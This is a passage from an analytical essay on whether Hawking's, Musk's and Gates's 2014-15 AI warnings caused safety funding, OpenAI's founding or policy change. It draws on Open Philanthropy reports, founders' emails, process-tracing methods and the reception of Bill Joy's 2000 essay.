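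The most useful document on the programme's effects is Open Philanthropy's *April 2017 Update on Grant to the Future of Life Institute* (2017), written a year and a half after the projects began. Its judgements are not independent, because Daniel Dewey, who made many of them, had helped FLI run the programme before he joined Open Philanthropy, and FLI's staff reviewed the text before publication. Dewey also had little confidence in his judgements, because he and his colleagues had not examined the projects in depth. Still, the update claims only a modest effect, although people with these connections had good reason to claim a large one.

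Open Philanthropy thought four of the 37 projects were particularly likely to help the field grow. Nine others seemed promising enough for it to have considered funding them itself, and unlikely to have happened without the programme. Six projects concerned policy and strategy, and at least some of these might well have gone ahead without it.

Another eight grants went to people or organisations in effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited money and time. Many of its members were worried about AI before any of the warnings. Open Philanthropy thought these eight recipients were somewhat likely to have done similar work without the grants. Such a grant could still make a difference. For example, AI Impacts, the group behind the researcher surveys, was already operating when it won $49,310. Grace (2015), in *New funding for AI Impacts*, expected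 the money to help keep a part-time researcher employed until September 2016. AI Impacts carried out its first survey in that extra year. Another donor might have provided the money instead, since the Future of Humanity Institute had just given AI Impacts $8,700.

The last two grants that Open Philanthropy singled out went to the Center for Applied Rationality, which teaches reasoning skills, and to its summer programme. Open Philanthropy later supported both directly.

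FLI reported that the programme had led to 43 peer-reviewed papers and to 87 workshops that grantees organised or took part in. That is a little over one paper per project, which is respectable after eighteen months. But these figures don't show how much of this activity resulted from the grants. Dietterich or Russell would have published papers in 2016 anyway, though perhaps on other subjects, and a researcher who spoke at a workshop may have been planning to attend already.

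Many of the three-year projects cost only around $60,000 a year on average, which surprised Open Philanthropy because it would expect a single graduate student to cost more. FLI had encouraged small budgets by advising finalists that proposals under $100,000 were more likely to succeed. A grant of that size can pay for part of a student's time or a few months of a researcher's salary, but it is hardly enough for a professor to move a whole laboratory onto a new problem.

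In 2017, Open Philanthropy was more worried than it had been in 2015 that some researchers might describe a proposal as AI safety and then carry on with work they would have done anyway, without trying to solve any open problem in controlling AI systems. Small grants may also have contributed to this practice, since a professor who can't afford to hire anyone new will naturally use the people and methods they already have. Open Philanthropy did not estimate how many grantees had done this, and it avoided criticising projects by name. If many had, the counts of 37 projects and 43 papers overstate the programme's effect.

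### A counterfactual tally

Open Philanthropy's five groups add up to 29 projects (4 + 9 + 6 + 8 + 2), which leaves eight that it did not describe. However, the groups may overlap. Bostrom's centre, for instance, worked on policy and had close ties to effective altruism. If the eight effective-altruism grants included all six policy projects and both rationality grants, the groups would cover only 21 projects and leave 16 undescribed.

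The safest lower estimate of the programme's effect is the nine projects that seemed unlikely without it, about a quarter of the total. The upper estimate is 29, which excludes only the eight effective-altruism grants. We can get a figure in between by assigning probabilities to "unlikely" and "somewhat likely". We invented the probabilities in the table below, using 50% wherever Open Philanthropy gave no opinion, and assumed that the groups don't overlap.

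| Group | Projects | Assumed chance that the project needed the programme | Expected number that needed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promising and unlikely otherwise | 9 | 80% | 7.2 |
| Effective-altruism recipients | 8 | 40% | 3.2 |
| Policy and strategy | 6 | 50% | 3.0 |
| Likely to help the field grow | 4 | 50% | 2.0 |
| Rationality training | 2 | 50% | 1.0 |
| Not described | 8 | 50% | 4.0 |
| **Total** | **37** | | **20.4** |

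On these assumptions, the programme was responsible for about 20 of the 37 projects, or 55%. The 14 projects in the last three groups are the most uncertain. Giving them a 30% chance of needing the programme, instead of 50%, lowers the total to about 18, and giving them 70% raises it to about 23. If Bostrom's $1.5 million centre had a 40% chance of needing the programme, 52% of the money paid for work that would not have happened without it.

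The tally treats a project as either happening or not, so it leaves out grants that made a project larger or brought it forward. It also doesn't adjust for relabelling, and doing so could reduce the figure considerably.

Open Philanthropy also examined what its own $1,186,000 added to Musk's money. About eight of the 37 projects were below the funding bar when it decided to contribute. In 2015, Open Philanthropy thought it "very unlikely" that FLI would have funded them without the grant. By 2017 it was less sure, because the panel might have kept some of them by cutting other teams' budgets. Six of the eight went fairly well in their first year, and two made less progress than expected.

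Amodei may also have influenced the grants as a member of the review panel. He argued for 11 proposals to go through to the second round, and ten did, probably because of him. Four of those ten won grants, so a single well-informed reviewer may have decided the outcome for a tenth of the programme's projects without saying anything in public.

### The National Science Foundation and DARPA

Government agencies spend far more on computer science than FLI could, so the programme's largest effect might have been on them. Open Philanthropy described two possible cases of such an effect, with much stronger evidence for one than the other.

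Hector Munoz-Avila, a programme director at the NSF, contacted Russell, and Open Philanthropy understood that the 2015 open letter was part of the reason. Russell then argued for including language similar to FLI's in an NSF call for proposals on intelligent systems that monitor and assess themselves. This is better documented than most claims about influence in 2015, since the official, the date range and the text are all known. Open Philanthropy concluded that academics like Russell could affect government calls for proposals more than it had thought.

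But Munoz-Avila's approach to the Berkeley computer scientist can be traced to the letter, and Open Philanthropy was not sure that FLI's grant programme had anything to do with the approach. Hawking and Musk had signed the letter, but Munoz-Avila might have contacted the computer scientist even if only AI researchers had signed it. It is also unclear how much the NSF spent as a result, or whether any of the money went to people who would not otherwise have received NSF grants.

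The second case was a DARPA programme on "explainable artificial intelligence", which is much the same subject as interpretability. Open Philanthropy thought the programme might be related to the interest and press coverage that FLI's grants had attracted, but said it had no specific information about a causal connection. FLI had funded a similar project at Carnegie Mellon University on getting AI systems to explain themselves, but a military agency has its own reasons for wanting such systems.

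Governments did eventually fund research explicitly described as controlling advanced AI. The British government's AI Security Institute launched an international fund for it in July 2025 and has since announced 60 grants, with total support of £27 million. The fund came more than a decade after Hawking's article, with many other events in between, so it is not evidence that the warnings had an effect.

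### Who gave and who did not

Of Hawking, Musk and Gates, only Musk is on record as funding AI safety research in 2015 or 2016. He and Open Philanthropy were the only funders of the Future of Life Institute's (FLI's) first round of grants. FLI's *Summer 2015 Newsletter* (2015) credits them with the money and mentions Hawking as a signatory of the letter on autonomous weapons and as the host of a discussion on Reddit. Gates is not listed among the programme's donors either. Hawking or Gates could have given privately, but FLI's announcements don't mention any such gift.

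Hawking was a professor and could not have been expected to give millions, but he lent his name to letters and advisory boards. Gates's absence is more striking, because he ran a foundation that gave away billions of dollars a year and had said he did not understand why some people were unconcerned. He kept to his existing causes, such as global health. His example suggests that a rich person can sincerely worry about superintelligence and still not regard it as something to spend money on.

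The two largest sums of 2015 came at the end of the year. In December the Leverhulme Trust, a British charity that funds research in all subjects, awarded £10 million (the $15 million in Conn's list) to the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, based in Cambridge. The centre's stated purpose was to study the short- and long-term opportunities and challenges of AI. The trust had given no public warning about AI and had no connection to Musk's money, though several of the academics who applied also worked at CSER. In 2017 AI Impacts still listed the centre among those just getting started, so little of the grant can have produced research by the end of 2016.

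OpenAI's backers promised far more. When OpenAI launched that same month, it named nine backers, including Musk, its co-chairman Sam Altman, the investors Reid Hoffman and Peter Thiel, and Amazon's cloud business. Together they had committed $1 billion to OpenAI, which aimed to develop AI for the benefit of humanity without having to earn a return for investors. It expected to spend only a tiny fraction of this money in the next few years. In 2024, during a dispute with Musk, OpenAI reported that he had given less than $45 million and other donors more than $90 million.

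Hardly any of OpenAI's early money went to safety research. AI Impacts estimated that OpenAI had the equivalent of 0.5 to 1.5 full-time safety researchers at the end of 2016, and assumed that each cost about $300,000 a year. That comes to between $150,000 and $450,000 a year, less than a two-thousandth of the $1 billion pledged. The rest of OpenAI's spending went mainly towards making AI more capable, so if the warnings contributed to its founding, most of the money they attracted went into building the technology they were about. Adding the $1 billion to the $10 million, as lists of 2015's achievements tend to do, greatly overstates how much safety research gained.

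### The money without the speeches

Open Philanthropy's grant allows a rough comparison between a donor famous for his warnings and one that few newspaper readers had heard of. Its $1,186,000 allowed the programme to fund about eight more projects at roughly $148,000 each, close to the programme's average of about $140,000 excluding the grant to Bostrom's centre. Researchers did as much per dollar for the little-known donor as for Musk, and six of those eight projects went fairly well. The comparison is imperfect because Open Philanthropy was adding to a programme that Musk's gift had already made possible, and his name may have attracted some of the 300 applications.

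The warnings could still be partly responsible for the grants if they made Musk more likely to give. If they raised the chance of his giving by 10 percentage points, their expected effect through his gift would be two of the 20 additional projects. If they raised it by 50 points, the expected effect would be ten.

Some evidence favors the lower figure. When Open Philanthropy gave FLI $100,000 for general support in 2016, it credited the Puerto Rico conference, a private meeting rather than a public warning, with allowing FLI to raise private funding and leading prominent people to take AI risk more seriously. But Open Philanthropy was describing what it had seen there, and may have known little about why Musk or anyone else had accepted the invitation. Payment records can't settle the matter either, since they would look the same whether or not Musk had publicly warned about AI in 2014.

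## What the documents of funders, founders and governments show

Open Philanthropy published an account of how it came to study AI risk, and a lawsuit made public the emails in which Musk and Sam Altman planned OpenAI. Such documents can show what people were thinking about and when, which payment records can't. They should be read cautiously, because many of the people who wrote or released them wanted readers to believe a particular version of events.

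### Process tracing

Social scientists use process tracing for this kind of material. They look within a single case for the evidence that each hypothesis predicts, rather than comparing many cases statistically. *Understanding Process Tracing* (Collier 2011) describes four tests, which differ in how much passing strengthens a hypothesis and how much failing weakens it.

A hoop test is one that a true hypothesis must pass. If the warnings first interested a funder in AI risk, for example, the funder can't have been holding meetings about it in 2011. Failing the test eliminates the hypothesis, but passing doesn't prove it, since a funder that started in June 2014 may have had some other reason. Passing a smoking-gun test nearly proves a hypothesis. An example would be finding a memo from June 2014 in which the funder's director wrote that Hawking's article had changed her mind. The lack of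 such a memo would weaken the hypothesis only a little, because people seldom write down what changed their minds.

Evidence that does both is called "doubly decisive", and evidence that does neither, such as two events happening close together, is called a "straw in the wind".

In an addendum from 2019, Collier recommended newer work that treats these differences as matters of degree and expresses them as probabilities. Let p be the probability of the hypothesis beforehand, a the chance of finding the evidence if the hypothesis is true, and b the chance of finding it if the hypothesis is false. Once a researcher has found the evidence, the probability becomes:

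p·a ÷ (p·a + (1 − p)·b)

Suppose, with invented figures, that the hypothesis starts at 25%.

| Test | a | b | Probability if the evidence turns up | Probability if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoop | 95% | 50% | 39% | 3% |
| Smoking gun | 30% | 2% | 83% | 19% |

Both tests become much weaker when the evidence is in doubt. Mahoney, another specialist in the method, notes that they then become straw-in-the-wind tests. If the records are so patchy that a is 60% and b is 50%, finding the evidence raises the probability from 25% to only 29%, and not finding it lowers the probability to 21%.

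Blatter's *Taking Terminology and Timing Seriously* counts "confessions", people's own statements about their reasons, alongside smoking guns as typical evidence in process tracing. A confession is most convincing when the speaker made it at the time and had nothing to gain from it. Most statements about 2014 and 2015 fail at least one of these conditions.

One of Collier's examples resembles the case of the warnings. Nina Tannenwald argued that public horror at the use of nuclear weapons in 1945 grew into a rule that American policymakers accepted, and that this helps to explain why they did not use the weapons in later crises. She had to show that the horror was real and widespread, and that it had reached the people making the decisions. For the warnings, the first step is easy because newspapers around the world repeated them. The second requires documents from the people who made the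 decisions.

### Open Philanthropy

Open Philanthropy's 2015 report *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, which helped it decide whether to look further into the field, lists many of the people its staff had talked to. GiveWell, the charity evaluator that Open Philanthropy grew out of, had the earliest of these conversations.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| February 2011 | GiveWell talks to staff of the Singularity Institute, later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute |
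| 2011 | GiveWell talks to Jaan Tallinn, a major donor to the institute |
| 2012 | GiveWell's co-founder Holden Karnofsky publishes his thoughts on the institute, including several objections |
| 2013 | Karnofsky, Dario Amodei and Jacob Steinhardt discuss strategy with the institute |
| 19 February 2014 | Conversation with Tom Mitchell, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University |
| 28 February 2014 | Conversation with Stuart Russell |
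| 28 April 2014 | Conversation with Tom Dietterich |
| 1 May 2014 | The Independent publishes Hawking's article |

The idea that the warnings introduced Open Philanthropy to AI risk therefore fails its hoop test by more than three years. Even the conversations with computer scientists had begun before May 2014. The conversation with Dietterich is less certain evidence, because a version of Hawking's article was already circulating in April and either Dietterich or Open Philanthropy could have read it. The conversations with Mitchell and Russell took place two months earlier.

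GiveWell said it was interested early on partly because its own readers cared about the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. This fits the hypothesis that an existing network was behind much of the later activity. Tallinn, who talked to GiveWell in 2011, later co-founded both CSER and FLI.

The dates leave open a weaker hypothesis, that Open Philanthropy had known the arguments for years but took them more seriously, or moved faster, once Hawking and Musk had repeated them. Its behaviour in 2014 gives little support to this. The staff had been trying to find out why mainstream computer scientists had hardly engaged with the arguments. When they heard that FLI was planning a conference on the subject, they paused the investigation and only kept up with major new material such as Bostrom's book and the replies to it. They must have heard of the conference before it began on 2 January 2015,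 so the pause probably covered Hawking's BBC interview and perhaps Musk's remarks at MIT. If the headlines had made Open Philanthropy hurry, it is unlikely to have paused its investigation while they were appearing.

The main text of Open Philanthropy's 2015 report mentions Musk only as a donor and doesn't mention Hawking or Gates. Reluctance to cite popular writing can't explain this, since the staff recommended two long, very informal posts by the blogger Tim Urban. Still, it is only weak evidence about whether the warnings influenced Open Philanthropy. A funder that wants to look careful would rather tell readers that it consulted professors than that it noticed a tweet, and Open Philanthropy wrote the report after the conference, when it already knew how things had turned out.

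Researchers' signatures on the 2015 open letter did count for something. Open Philanthropy thought that mainstream computer scientists had paid little attention to these risks before the letter, apart from some discussions it found unconvincing. But it was unsure whether the signatories believed that losing control of advanced AI was a problem worth researching, because that topic was one of many in the research priorities attached to the letter. It considered both possibilities:

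- If the signatories did believe it, their support was a reason to take the problem more seriously.
- If they did not, they had signed without looking closely at the question or adding a disclaimer. The people best placed to examine the risk were then failing to do so, which was a reason to be concerned and to invest in preparing for it.

This argument leads to more concern whatever the signatories meant. It isn't quite circular, because the first possibility bears on whether the danger is real and the second on whether anyone competent is managing it. But it does make the letter less decisive. If Open Philanthropy would have wanted to act whether or not the signatories were sincere, their sincerity can't have mattered much to the decision, and Hawking's would have mattered even less.

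Karnofsky explained the next and larger step, the decision to make AI a major priority for 2016. Karnofsky, in *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (a blog post with the same main title as the 2015 report), wrote that he had long considered the cause important and neglected. What had held him back was doubt that anyone could do useful work on a technology so far in the future. He gave two reasons for changing his mind:

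- He had come to think there was at least a 10% chance within 20 years of "transformative AI", meaning AI that changes the world as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did.
- Conversations about open technical problems had convinced him that there was plenty to work on, however long transformative AI took.

Neither reason involves a celebrity. His staff had also asked to talk to 35 AI researchers, seeking out critics in particular, and 25 agreed. They met fewer strong sceptics than they expected, although a few well-known researchers who may have been sceptical declined to talk. Most of the 25 had not spent much time on the question. The 2016 surveys found roughly the same. These findings suggest that two years of headlines had left many researchers mildly sympathetic to safety work but with few firm opinions about it.

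Karnofsky did think that publicity had had an effect, and he mostly disliked it. He believed that raising the profile of the risks had contributed "to some degree" to crude or inaccurate accounts in the media. He feared that this could lead to premature regulation, and that researchers who opposed regulation would then become hostile to any discussion of risk. He did not name Hawking, Musk or Gates, and the comment could equally apply to FLI or to journalists. His criticism is still useful evidence because he was about to commit a lot of his senior staff's time to the cause, so it would have suited him better to say that the attention had helped.

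Karnofsky also listed the attention from "some high-profile people" as a reason to doubt that the cause was still neglected. Open Philanthropy preferred causes that others overlooked, so a famous supporter could count slightly against a cause. He still concluded that AI risk was highly neglected.

The publicity may have added one kind of work to what Open Philanthropy wanted to fund. Karnofsky thought the risks had by then received so much attention, some of it exaggerated, that hasty government action was a real possibility. He was therefore interested in funding careful public analysis of whether governments should intervene, even if the analysts concluded that they should not. If the warnings contributed to that attention, they affected a funder's plans, though probably not in a way Musk had in mind when he spoke of regulatory oversight.

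### How Hawking and Musk came to warn

Open Philanthropy had heard the argument from the people who developed it. Hawking and Musk may have heard it from them too, in which case they were repeating an existing network's argument.

Hawking fits this description fairly well. Two of his co-authors on the May 2014 article, Tegmark and Russell, sat with him on CSER's advisory board, and Tegmark was founding FLI at the time. Even when he spoke alone to the BBC in December, his main point, that a machine could redesign itself faster and faster, was close to what Irving Good had written in 1965.

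This evidence passes a hoop test, because Hawking knew the network's members before he spoke, as he must have if they supplied his argument. But if he had already worried about AI for years, he might have joined CSER's board and looked for co-authors for that reason. The article was partly other people's work, whoever proposed it. A dated message in which Tegmark or Russell sent Hawking a finished draft to sign would nearly prove that he was passing on the network's argument, while a message in which Hawking proposed the article would count heavily against that.

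Musk recommended Bostrom's book in August 2014, but he had already warned about AI in June, before the book came out. The book can't have started his concern unless he had read a draft, though it may well have strengthened it. A reader commenting on *OpenAI Email Archives*, a collection of the founders' correspondence on the forum LessWrong, states that Musk and Altman both read the book and each met Bostrom at least once in 2015. The reader cites no document, and Musk had already given his warnings by 2015.

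Musk has named Larry Page, the co-founder of Google, as someone who influenced him by disagreeing. In April 2026, Musk testified in his lawsuit against OpenAI that he and Page used to discuss AI. According to The Indian Express' *Elon Musk says OpenAI abandoned ‘charity’ mission*, he told the court he had asked Page what would happen if AI wiped out all humans. Musk said Page answered that this would be fine as long as AI survived, and called him a "speciesist" for caring more about humans.

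Accounts conflict on when this quarrel happened. LessWrong readers quoted Walter Isaacson's biography of Musk, which dates it to 2013, and a New York Times article, which places it at a party, apparently later. If it happened in 2013, it could have prompted both Musk's warnings and his support for OpenAI, which would make it a confounder. If it happened in the summer of 2015, it came after all his 2014 warnings and can't explain them. There may also have been several quarrels, which a man recalling them eleven years later could have combined into one.

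Demis Hassabis, one of DeepMind's founders, also influenced Musk, but according to the emails he did so mainly as a rival. Musk wrote to his OpenAI colleagues in February 2016 that DeepMind, by then owned by Google, was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that it would be very bad news if the company won. His colleagues Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever later reminded him of his concern that Hassabis could create a dictatorship based on AI. Musk shared the worry in Hawking's co-written article about whether anyone could control a superintelligence, but he also worried about who would control it.

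Musk's $10 million gift is easier to connect with the network, since he advised CSER and announced the gift ten days after speaking at FLI's conference. He gave the researchers' letter as his reason, but the letter was only a few days old, and FLI had a detailed call for proposals ready a week after his announcement. Planning the programme probably took longer than that, so Musk may have decided to give before the letter became public, in which case it gave him a good public reason for the gift but did not prompt it. The researchers could still have persuaded him in person, at the conference or before it.

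Gates is the clearest case of one warning encouraging another, since he said he agreed with Musk. He evidently knew what Musk had said, though Musk may not have persuaded him. Of the three men, Gates has the weakest visible connection to CSER or FLI.

Hawking could be a carrier and still be important. The Future of Humanity Institute had existed for nine years and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute for longer, but few newspaper readers had heard of either. Collier points out in his addendum that rival explanations can be compatible and that one may include another. The network may have produced the argument and the celebrities may have brought it an audience, in which case anything that depended on publicity needed both.

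People inside the network, or close to it like Open Philanthropy's staff, already knew the argument, so they had little to learn from a headline. Any large effect of the warnings should therefore appear among people further away, such as entrepreneurs and politicians.

### OpenAI's founders

On 25 May 2015, Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, emailed Musk that he had been thinking about whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI and had concluded "almost definitely not". If it was going to happen anyway, he thought, it would be good for "someone other than Google" to do it first. He asked whether Y Combinator should start a Manhattan Project for AI, with a non-profit holding the technology for the world. Musk replied two hours later that it was "probably worth a conversation".

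A month later Altman sent a fuller plan. The laboratory would build the first general AI and use it for "individual empowerment", with safety as "a first-class requirement". He wanted to start with seven to ten people and have five others govern the technology. For those five he suggested himself, Musk, Gates, the eBay founder Pierre Omidyar and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Musk answered, "Agree on all".

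So the founders cited safety as a reason at the time, and did not invent it later for the court. Their other main reason was Google. In their 2015 emails, neither Altman nor Musk refers to anything that Hawking, Gates or Musk had said publicly about AI. If Altman had written that Musk's speech at MIT had made him worry, that would be strong evidence for the hypothesis that the warnings led to OpenAI. The lack of such a remark weakens the hypothesis only slightly, since Altman had no need to tell Musk what Musk had said.

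All five men on the list were rich and came from the technology industry, which explains Gates's inclusion at least as well as his comment on Reddit five months earlier does. Omidyar and Moskovitz were also on the list, and neither was known for warning about AI.

The warnings are more likely to have mattered because people with a proposal like Altman's could learn from them whom to approach. Anyone who had followed the news for the past year knew that Musk was rich and afraid of AI. Altman and Musk seem to have known each other already, judging by the tone of the first email and the speed of the reply, and Altman may have heard Musk's views in private. But because Musk's fears were public, Altman had good reason to mention safety and Google whatever he thought of them himself. The emails are therefore better evidence of what would persuade Musk than of what motivated Altman.

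Altman valued Musk's fame as well. He wrote that even if Musk had no time for the project, his public support would help with recruiting. However, the founders did not use the language of the warnings to recruit. In November, Brockman wanted the announcement to appeal to researchers and to present the laboratory as a neutral newcomer. Musk preferred something that would make the general public root for them, but by December he wrote that the whole point was to attract talented people. In his draft of the opening paragraphs, he promised AI that would benefit humanity and not be "overly concentrated", and Altman's revision was similar. Neither version mentioned extinction, superintelligence or demons. The founders may have left these out because they knew how LeCun and others had reacted to them, or simply because they wanted to sound hopeful to recruits.

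The size of the commitment had more to do with competitors' spending. Brockman's draft apparently gave a figure of $100 million. Musk thought this would sound "hopeless" beside what Google and Facebook were spending, so he proposed announcing $1 billion and promised to cover whatever others did not provide.

The first clear link between the warnings and OpenAI in Musk's correspondence dates from April 2016. A journalist working with the New York Times columnist Maureen Dowd asked him to respond to Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, who had called Musk's fears "hysterical". Musk replied that powerful technologies are double-edged and that it was wise to be cautious and spread AI's power widely, adding, "That is why we created OpenAI." He wrote this only four months after OpenAI's launch, which makes it better evidence than his testimony a decade later, although he was writing for a newspaper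 and answering an insult.

By 2024 everyone involved had a reason to shape the story of OpenAI's founding. Musk was suing OpenAI for abandoning its charitable purpose, so it helped his case if he had founded it to protect humanity. He told the jury that AI "could also kill us all" and that he had wanted a counterpoint to Google (Gold, Delouya and Maruf, 2026, *Takeaways from day 1 of the Elon Musk and Sam Altman trial*). OpenAI's lawyer replied that Musk had pushed for a profit-making structure, left when he could not have full control, and sued only after starting a competitor, xAI. A jury rejected the lawsuit in May 2026 (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*), but the verdict doesn't settle why anyone acted as they did in 2015.

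OpenAI had published its own selection of the emails during the dispute, under the title *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit*. In its summary, OpenAI (2024) quoted Musk as writing in November 2015 that the structure "doesn't seem optimal" and that a standard company with a parallel non-profit would probably be better. OpenAI replaced the sentence between those two statements with an ellipsis. In that sentence, which appears in the full email further down the page, Musk gave his reason, which was that paying staff a non-profit salary along with stock in Y Combinator would confuse their incentives. With the sentence included, he sounds less like he is looking for profit and more like he is criticising a pay scheme.

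The emails also cast doubt on Musk's testimony that he came up with the idea for OpenAI. The earliest email in the collection is from Altman, proposing the project, and Musk's reply doesn't read as if the idea had been his, though they may have discussed it earlier. The emails and the testimony do agree about Google. Mint's *Elon Musk vs Sam Altman Day 2* reports that Musk described OpenAI as a non-profit counterweight to Google, and Altman had made the same point in the third sentence of his first email.

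Altman reasoned that since nobody could stop AI, it would be better for his own group to build it than for Google to. This turns a belief in the danger into a reason to build the technology, and it is also the best evidence in these documents for one way the warnings may have backfired. In January 2016, a correspondent whose name is redacted in the court filings raised a related problem, telling Musk that giving AI away openly might increase the risk. Sutskever answered that it would make sense to become less open as AI got closer, and Musk agreed.

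Karnofsky observed that year that Musk was putting his time and significant money into OpenAI. Musk's fear of AI therefore seems to have led him to fund both safety research and a new competitor in the AI race. But this was an effect of his own beliefs rather than his speeches, and nothing in the founders' emails from 2015 shows that the speeches persuaded anyone else to join the race.

### Governments

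Galanos looked for the influence of prominent people's statements from 2014 to 2018 in policy documents from the European Union, Britain and the United States. Galanos calls Hawking and Musk "expanding experts", people with undoubted expertise in one field who speak with authority on another. Galanos traces an impact of their statements on the documents, notes that AI experts were largely missing from the debates, and recommends bringing more of them into policymaking. In a later talk, *The Social Construction of AI as Existential Risk*, Galanos repeated that Hawking and Musk had influenced "AI policy discourse" despite having little or no knowledge of AI programming.

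The claim about missing experts needs some qualification, because Russell co-wrote the first warning and leading AI researchers signed the 2015 open letter. But it may well describe how politicians experienced the debate, if they followed it mainly through newspaper headlines.

"Discourse" also means only what politicians and officials talk about, which can change a great deal without changing what they decide. A committee might quote Musk in its introduction to show that AI is topical, then recommend better computing lessons. A document's value as evidence of the warnings' effect therefore depends on where and how it mentions them.

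| What the document contains | What it shows |
|---|---|
| A quotation from Hawking or Musk | The writers had heard the warning and thought readers would recognise it |
| A discussion of losing control of AI | They thought the subject relevant, but may have taken it from Bostrom, the open letter or a witness |
| A recommendation about losing control of AI | They thought somebody should act, for whatever reason |
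| A recommendation missing from an earlier draft, with a record that a warning prompted it | The warning changed a decision |

Only the last row comes close to a smoking gun. The first isn't a proper hoop test, because a warning can influence officials who never cite it. Tracing statements forward into documents also tends to find the documents that mention them. To know how common such mentions were, a researcher would also have to count the AI policy documents without them.

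A recent British example belongs in the first row. In autumn 2025, during an inquiry into AI by the parliamentary Joint Committee on Human Rights, its chairman, David Alton, quoted Hawking and Geoffrey Hinton on threats to human existence. He said in Alton (2025), *Joint Committee on Human Rights inquiry into artificial intelligence and human rights*, that these warnings put the inquiry's importance in context. The committee then took evidence on human rights and the regulation of AI from the director of Big Brother Watch, which campaigns against surveillance. Hawking's words were evidently still useful eleven years later for showing that a subject was serious. But the inquiry might have happened without them, particularly as Hinton, a leading AI researcher, had since given much the same warning.

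Tech Times' *Elon Musk Says He Warned Obama About AI Risks* (2026) reports Musk's testimony that he warned then-President Barack Obama about AI in 2015. If he did, it was a private conversation that few people without his fame and wealth could have had, and it would count as an effect of his access to the president, not of his public warnings. The only evidence for it here is his own recollection, given at a trial where he wanted the jury to believe he had always cared about the danger. Even if his account is accurate, Obama may not have acted on the warning.

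The NSF official's approach to Russell is much better evidence of influence on a government than either of these, but as far as Open Philanthropy knew, the researchers' letter partly prompted the approach.

The warnings may have had little effect on policy in 2015 and 2016 because hardly anyone who took them seriously was pressing governments to act. Far more people were asking for research money than for a law on superintelligence. Musk had said at MIT that he leaned towards regulatory oversight, but in June 2015 he and Altman had a letter about regulation that they did not send. Altman suggested releasing it himself once their laboratory was under way, and was happy to leave Musk's name off. Musk agreed. Open Philanthropy thought that lobbying for regulation would be premature because people understood the risks and the options so poorly. Karnofsky went further and thought regulation at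 that stage would probably be unhelpful or even do harm.

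## What followed Bill Joy's essay of 2000

In April 2000, more than a decade before the warnings by Hawking, Musk and Gates, the computer scientist Bill Joy warned in Wired that machines might replace humanity. The magazine had spent most of the previous decade celebrating digital technology, and his essay caused a stir. The common view that it launched no lasting field of research holds up fairly well for AI, but is at best half true for nanotechnology (making materials and devices at the scale of atoms and molecules), which Joy also warned about. If the view were right, it would suggest that a famous person's alarm achieves little by itself.

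### The case for giving up research

Joy was a co-founder and the chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, a large computer company. He had developed Berkeley's version of the Unix operating system and later worked on the Java programming language, so it was hard to dismiss him as an enemy of technology.

In *Why the future doesn't need us*, Joy (2000) traced his worry to a conversation in a hotel bar in the autumn of 1998. The inventor Ray Kurzweil was arguing that people would become robots or merge with them, and gave Joy part of a forthcoming book. One passage described people becoming so dependent on machines that turning them off would amount to suicide. Readers learned only on the next page that its author was Theodore Kaczynski, the "Unabomber", whose bombs had killed three people. Joy thought Kaczynski's actions criminally insane but saw some merit in the passage and felt he had to answer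 it.

Joy's argument covered genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics. Nuclear weapons require rare materials and protected information, but he expected that knowledge alone would soon let a small group, or even one person, cause mass destruction with these newer technologies. He also wrote that their products could copy themselves, whereas a bomb "is blown up only once".

Self-replication is dangerous because the number of machines keeps doubling. Suppose, for illustration, that a microscopic machine takes an hour to build a copy of itself, and that every copy does the same. One machine becomes 1,024 after ten hours and almost 17 million after a day. The growth stops when the machines run out of material or energy, so the damage depends on what they can consume.

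Joy feared something different from each technology:

- With genetic engineering, a terrorist could design a new plague, or an accident could release one.
- In nanotechnology, tiny machines could outcompete living things and destroy the biosphere, an outcome known as "gray goo".
- In robotics, an intelligent robot could make improved copies of itself, and humans might not survive competition with the new species.

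Joy also thought that nanotechnology would make intelligent robots possible. He had expected computer chips to stop improving in about 2010, until a physicist told him in 1999 that circuits built from single molecules had become practical. He then expected another 30 years of progress and, by 2030, computers a million times as powerful, which he thought would probably be enough for an intelligent robot. That increase is about 20 doublings, or one every 18 months.

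Joy considered other remedies before settling on relinquishment, which meant giving up the most dangerous technologies by "limiting our pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge". He thought that moving into space would leave most people behind, and that the same problems might follow those who left. The engineer Eric Drexler had proposed a kind of immune system against rogue nanomachines, but Joy thought it might attack the biosphere. His model for relinquishment was the United States' unilateral decision to abandon biological weapons.

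That precedent doesn't carry over well, because a government can give up a weapon without losing a market, whereas companies were developing Joy's three technologies to sell. Joy admitted that inspectors would have to intrude on privacy and trade secrets. He also didn't specify which research should stop, so even a roboticist who agreed with him couldn't tell whether to stop their own work.

### How scientists replied

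*Too Little, Too Late?* (Bennett and Sarewitz, 2005), a history of nanotechnology policy, reports that the Washington Post and the New York Times covered the essay. Joy also appeared on CNN and spoke at forums of the Aspen Institute, which brings together leaders from different fields.

Drexler had described much the same danger as Joy in his 1986 book *Engines of Creation*, but few people outside the field noticed. In *Small Is Powerful*, Sarewitz and Woodhouse attribute the greater attention Joy received to his standing in the computer industry. Because Joy and Drexler gave similar warnings, comparing their reception comes close to testing the effect of fame. But Joy was more pessimistic than Drexler, who thought people could manage the danger, and by 2000 there was far more nanotechnology for newspapers to write about.

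The best-known reply came within weeks from John Seely Brown, chief scientist of Xerox, and Paul Duguid, a social researcher at Berkeley. Brown and Duguid (2000), in *A Response to Bill Joy and the Doom-and-Gloom Technofuturists*, accused Joy of tunnel vision, saying he saw technology advancing but overlooked the governments, courts, protesters and customers who would get in its way. They pointed out that enthusiasts in the 1950s had predicted a small nuclear power plant in every home, but protests, regulation, treaties and accidents had since greatly slowed nuclear power. They saw the same thing happening to genetically modified food, which had looked unstoppable a year earlier but was now facing consumer boycotts.

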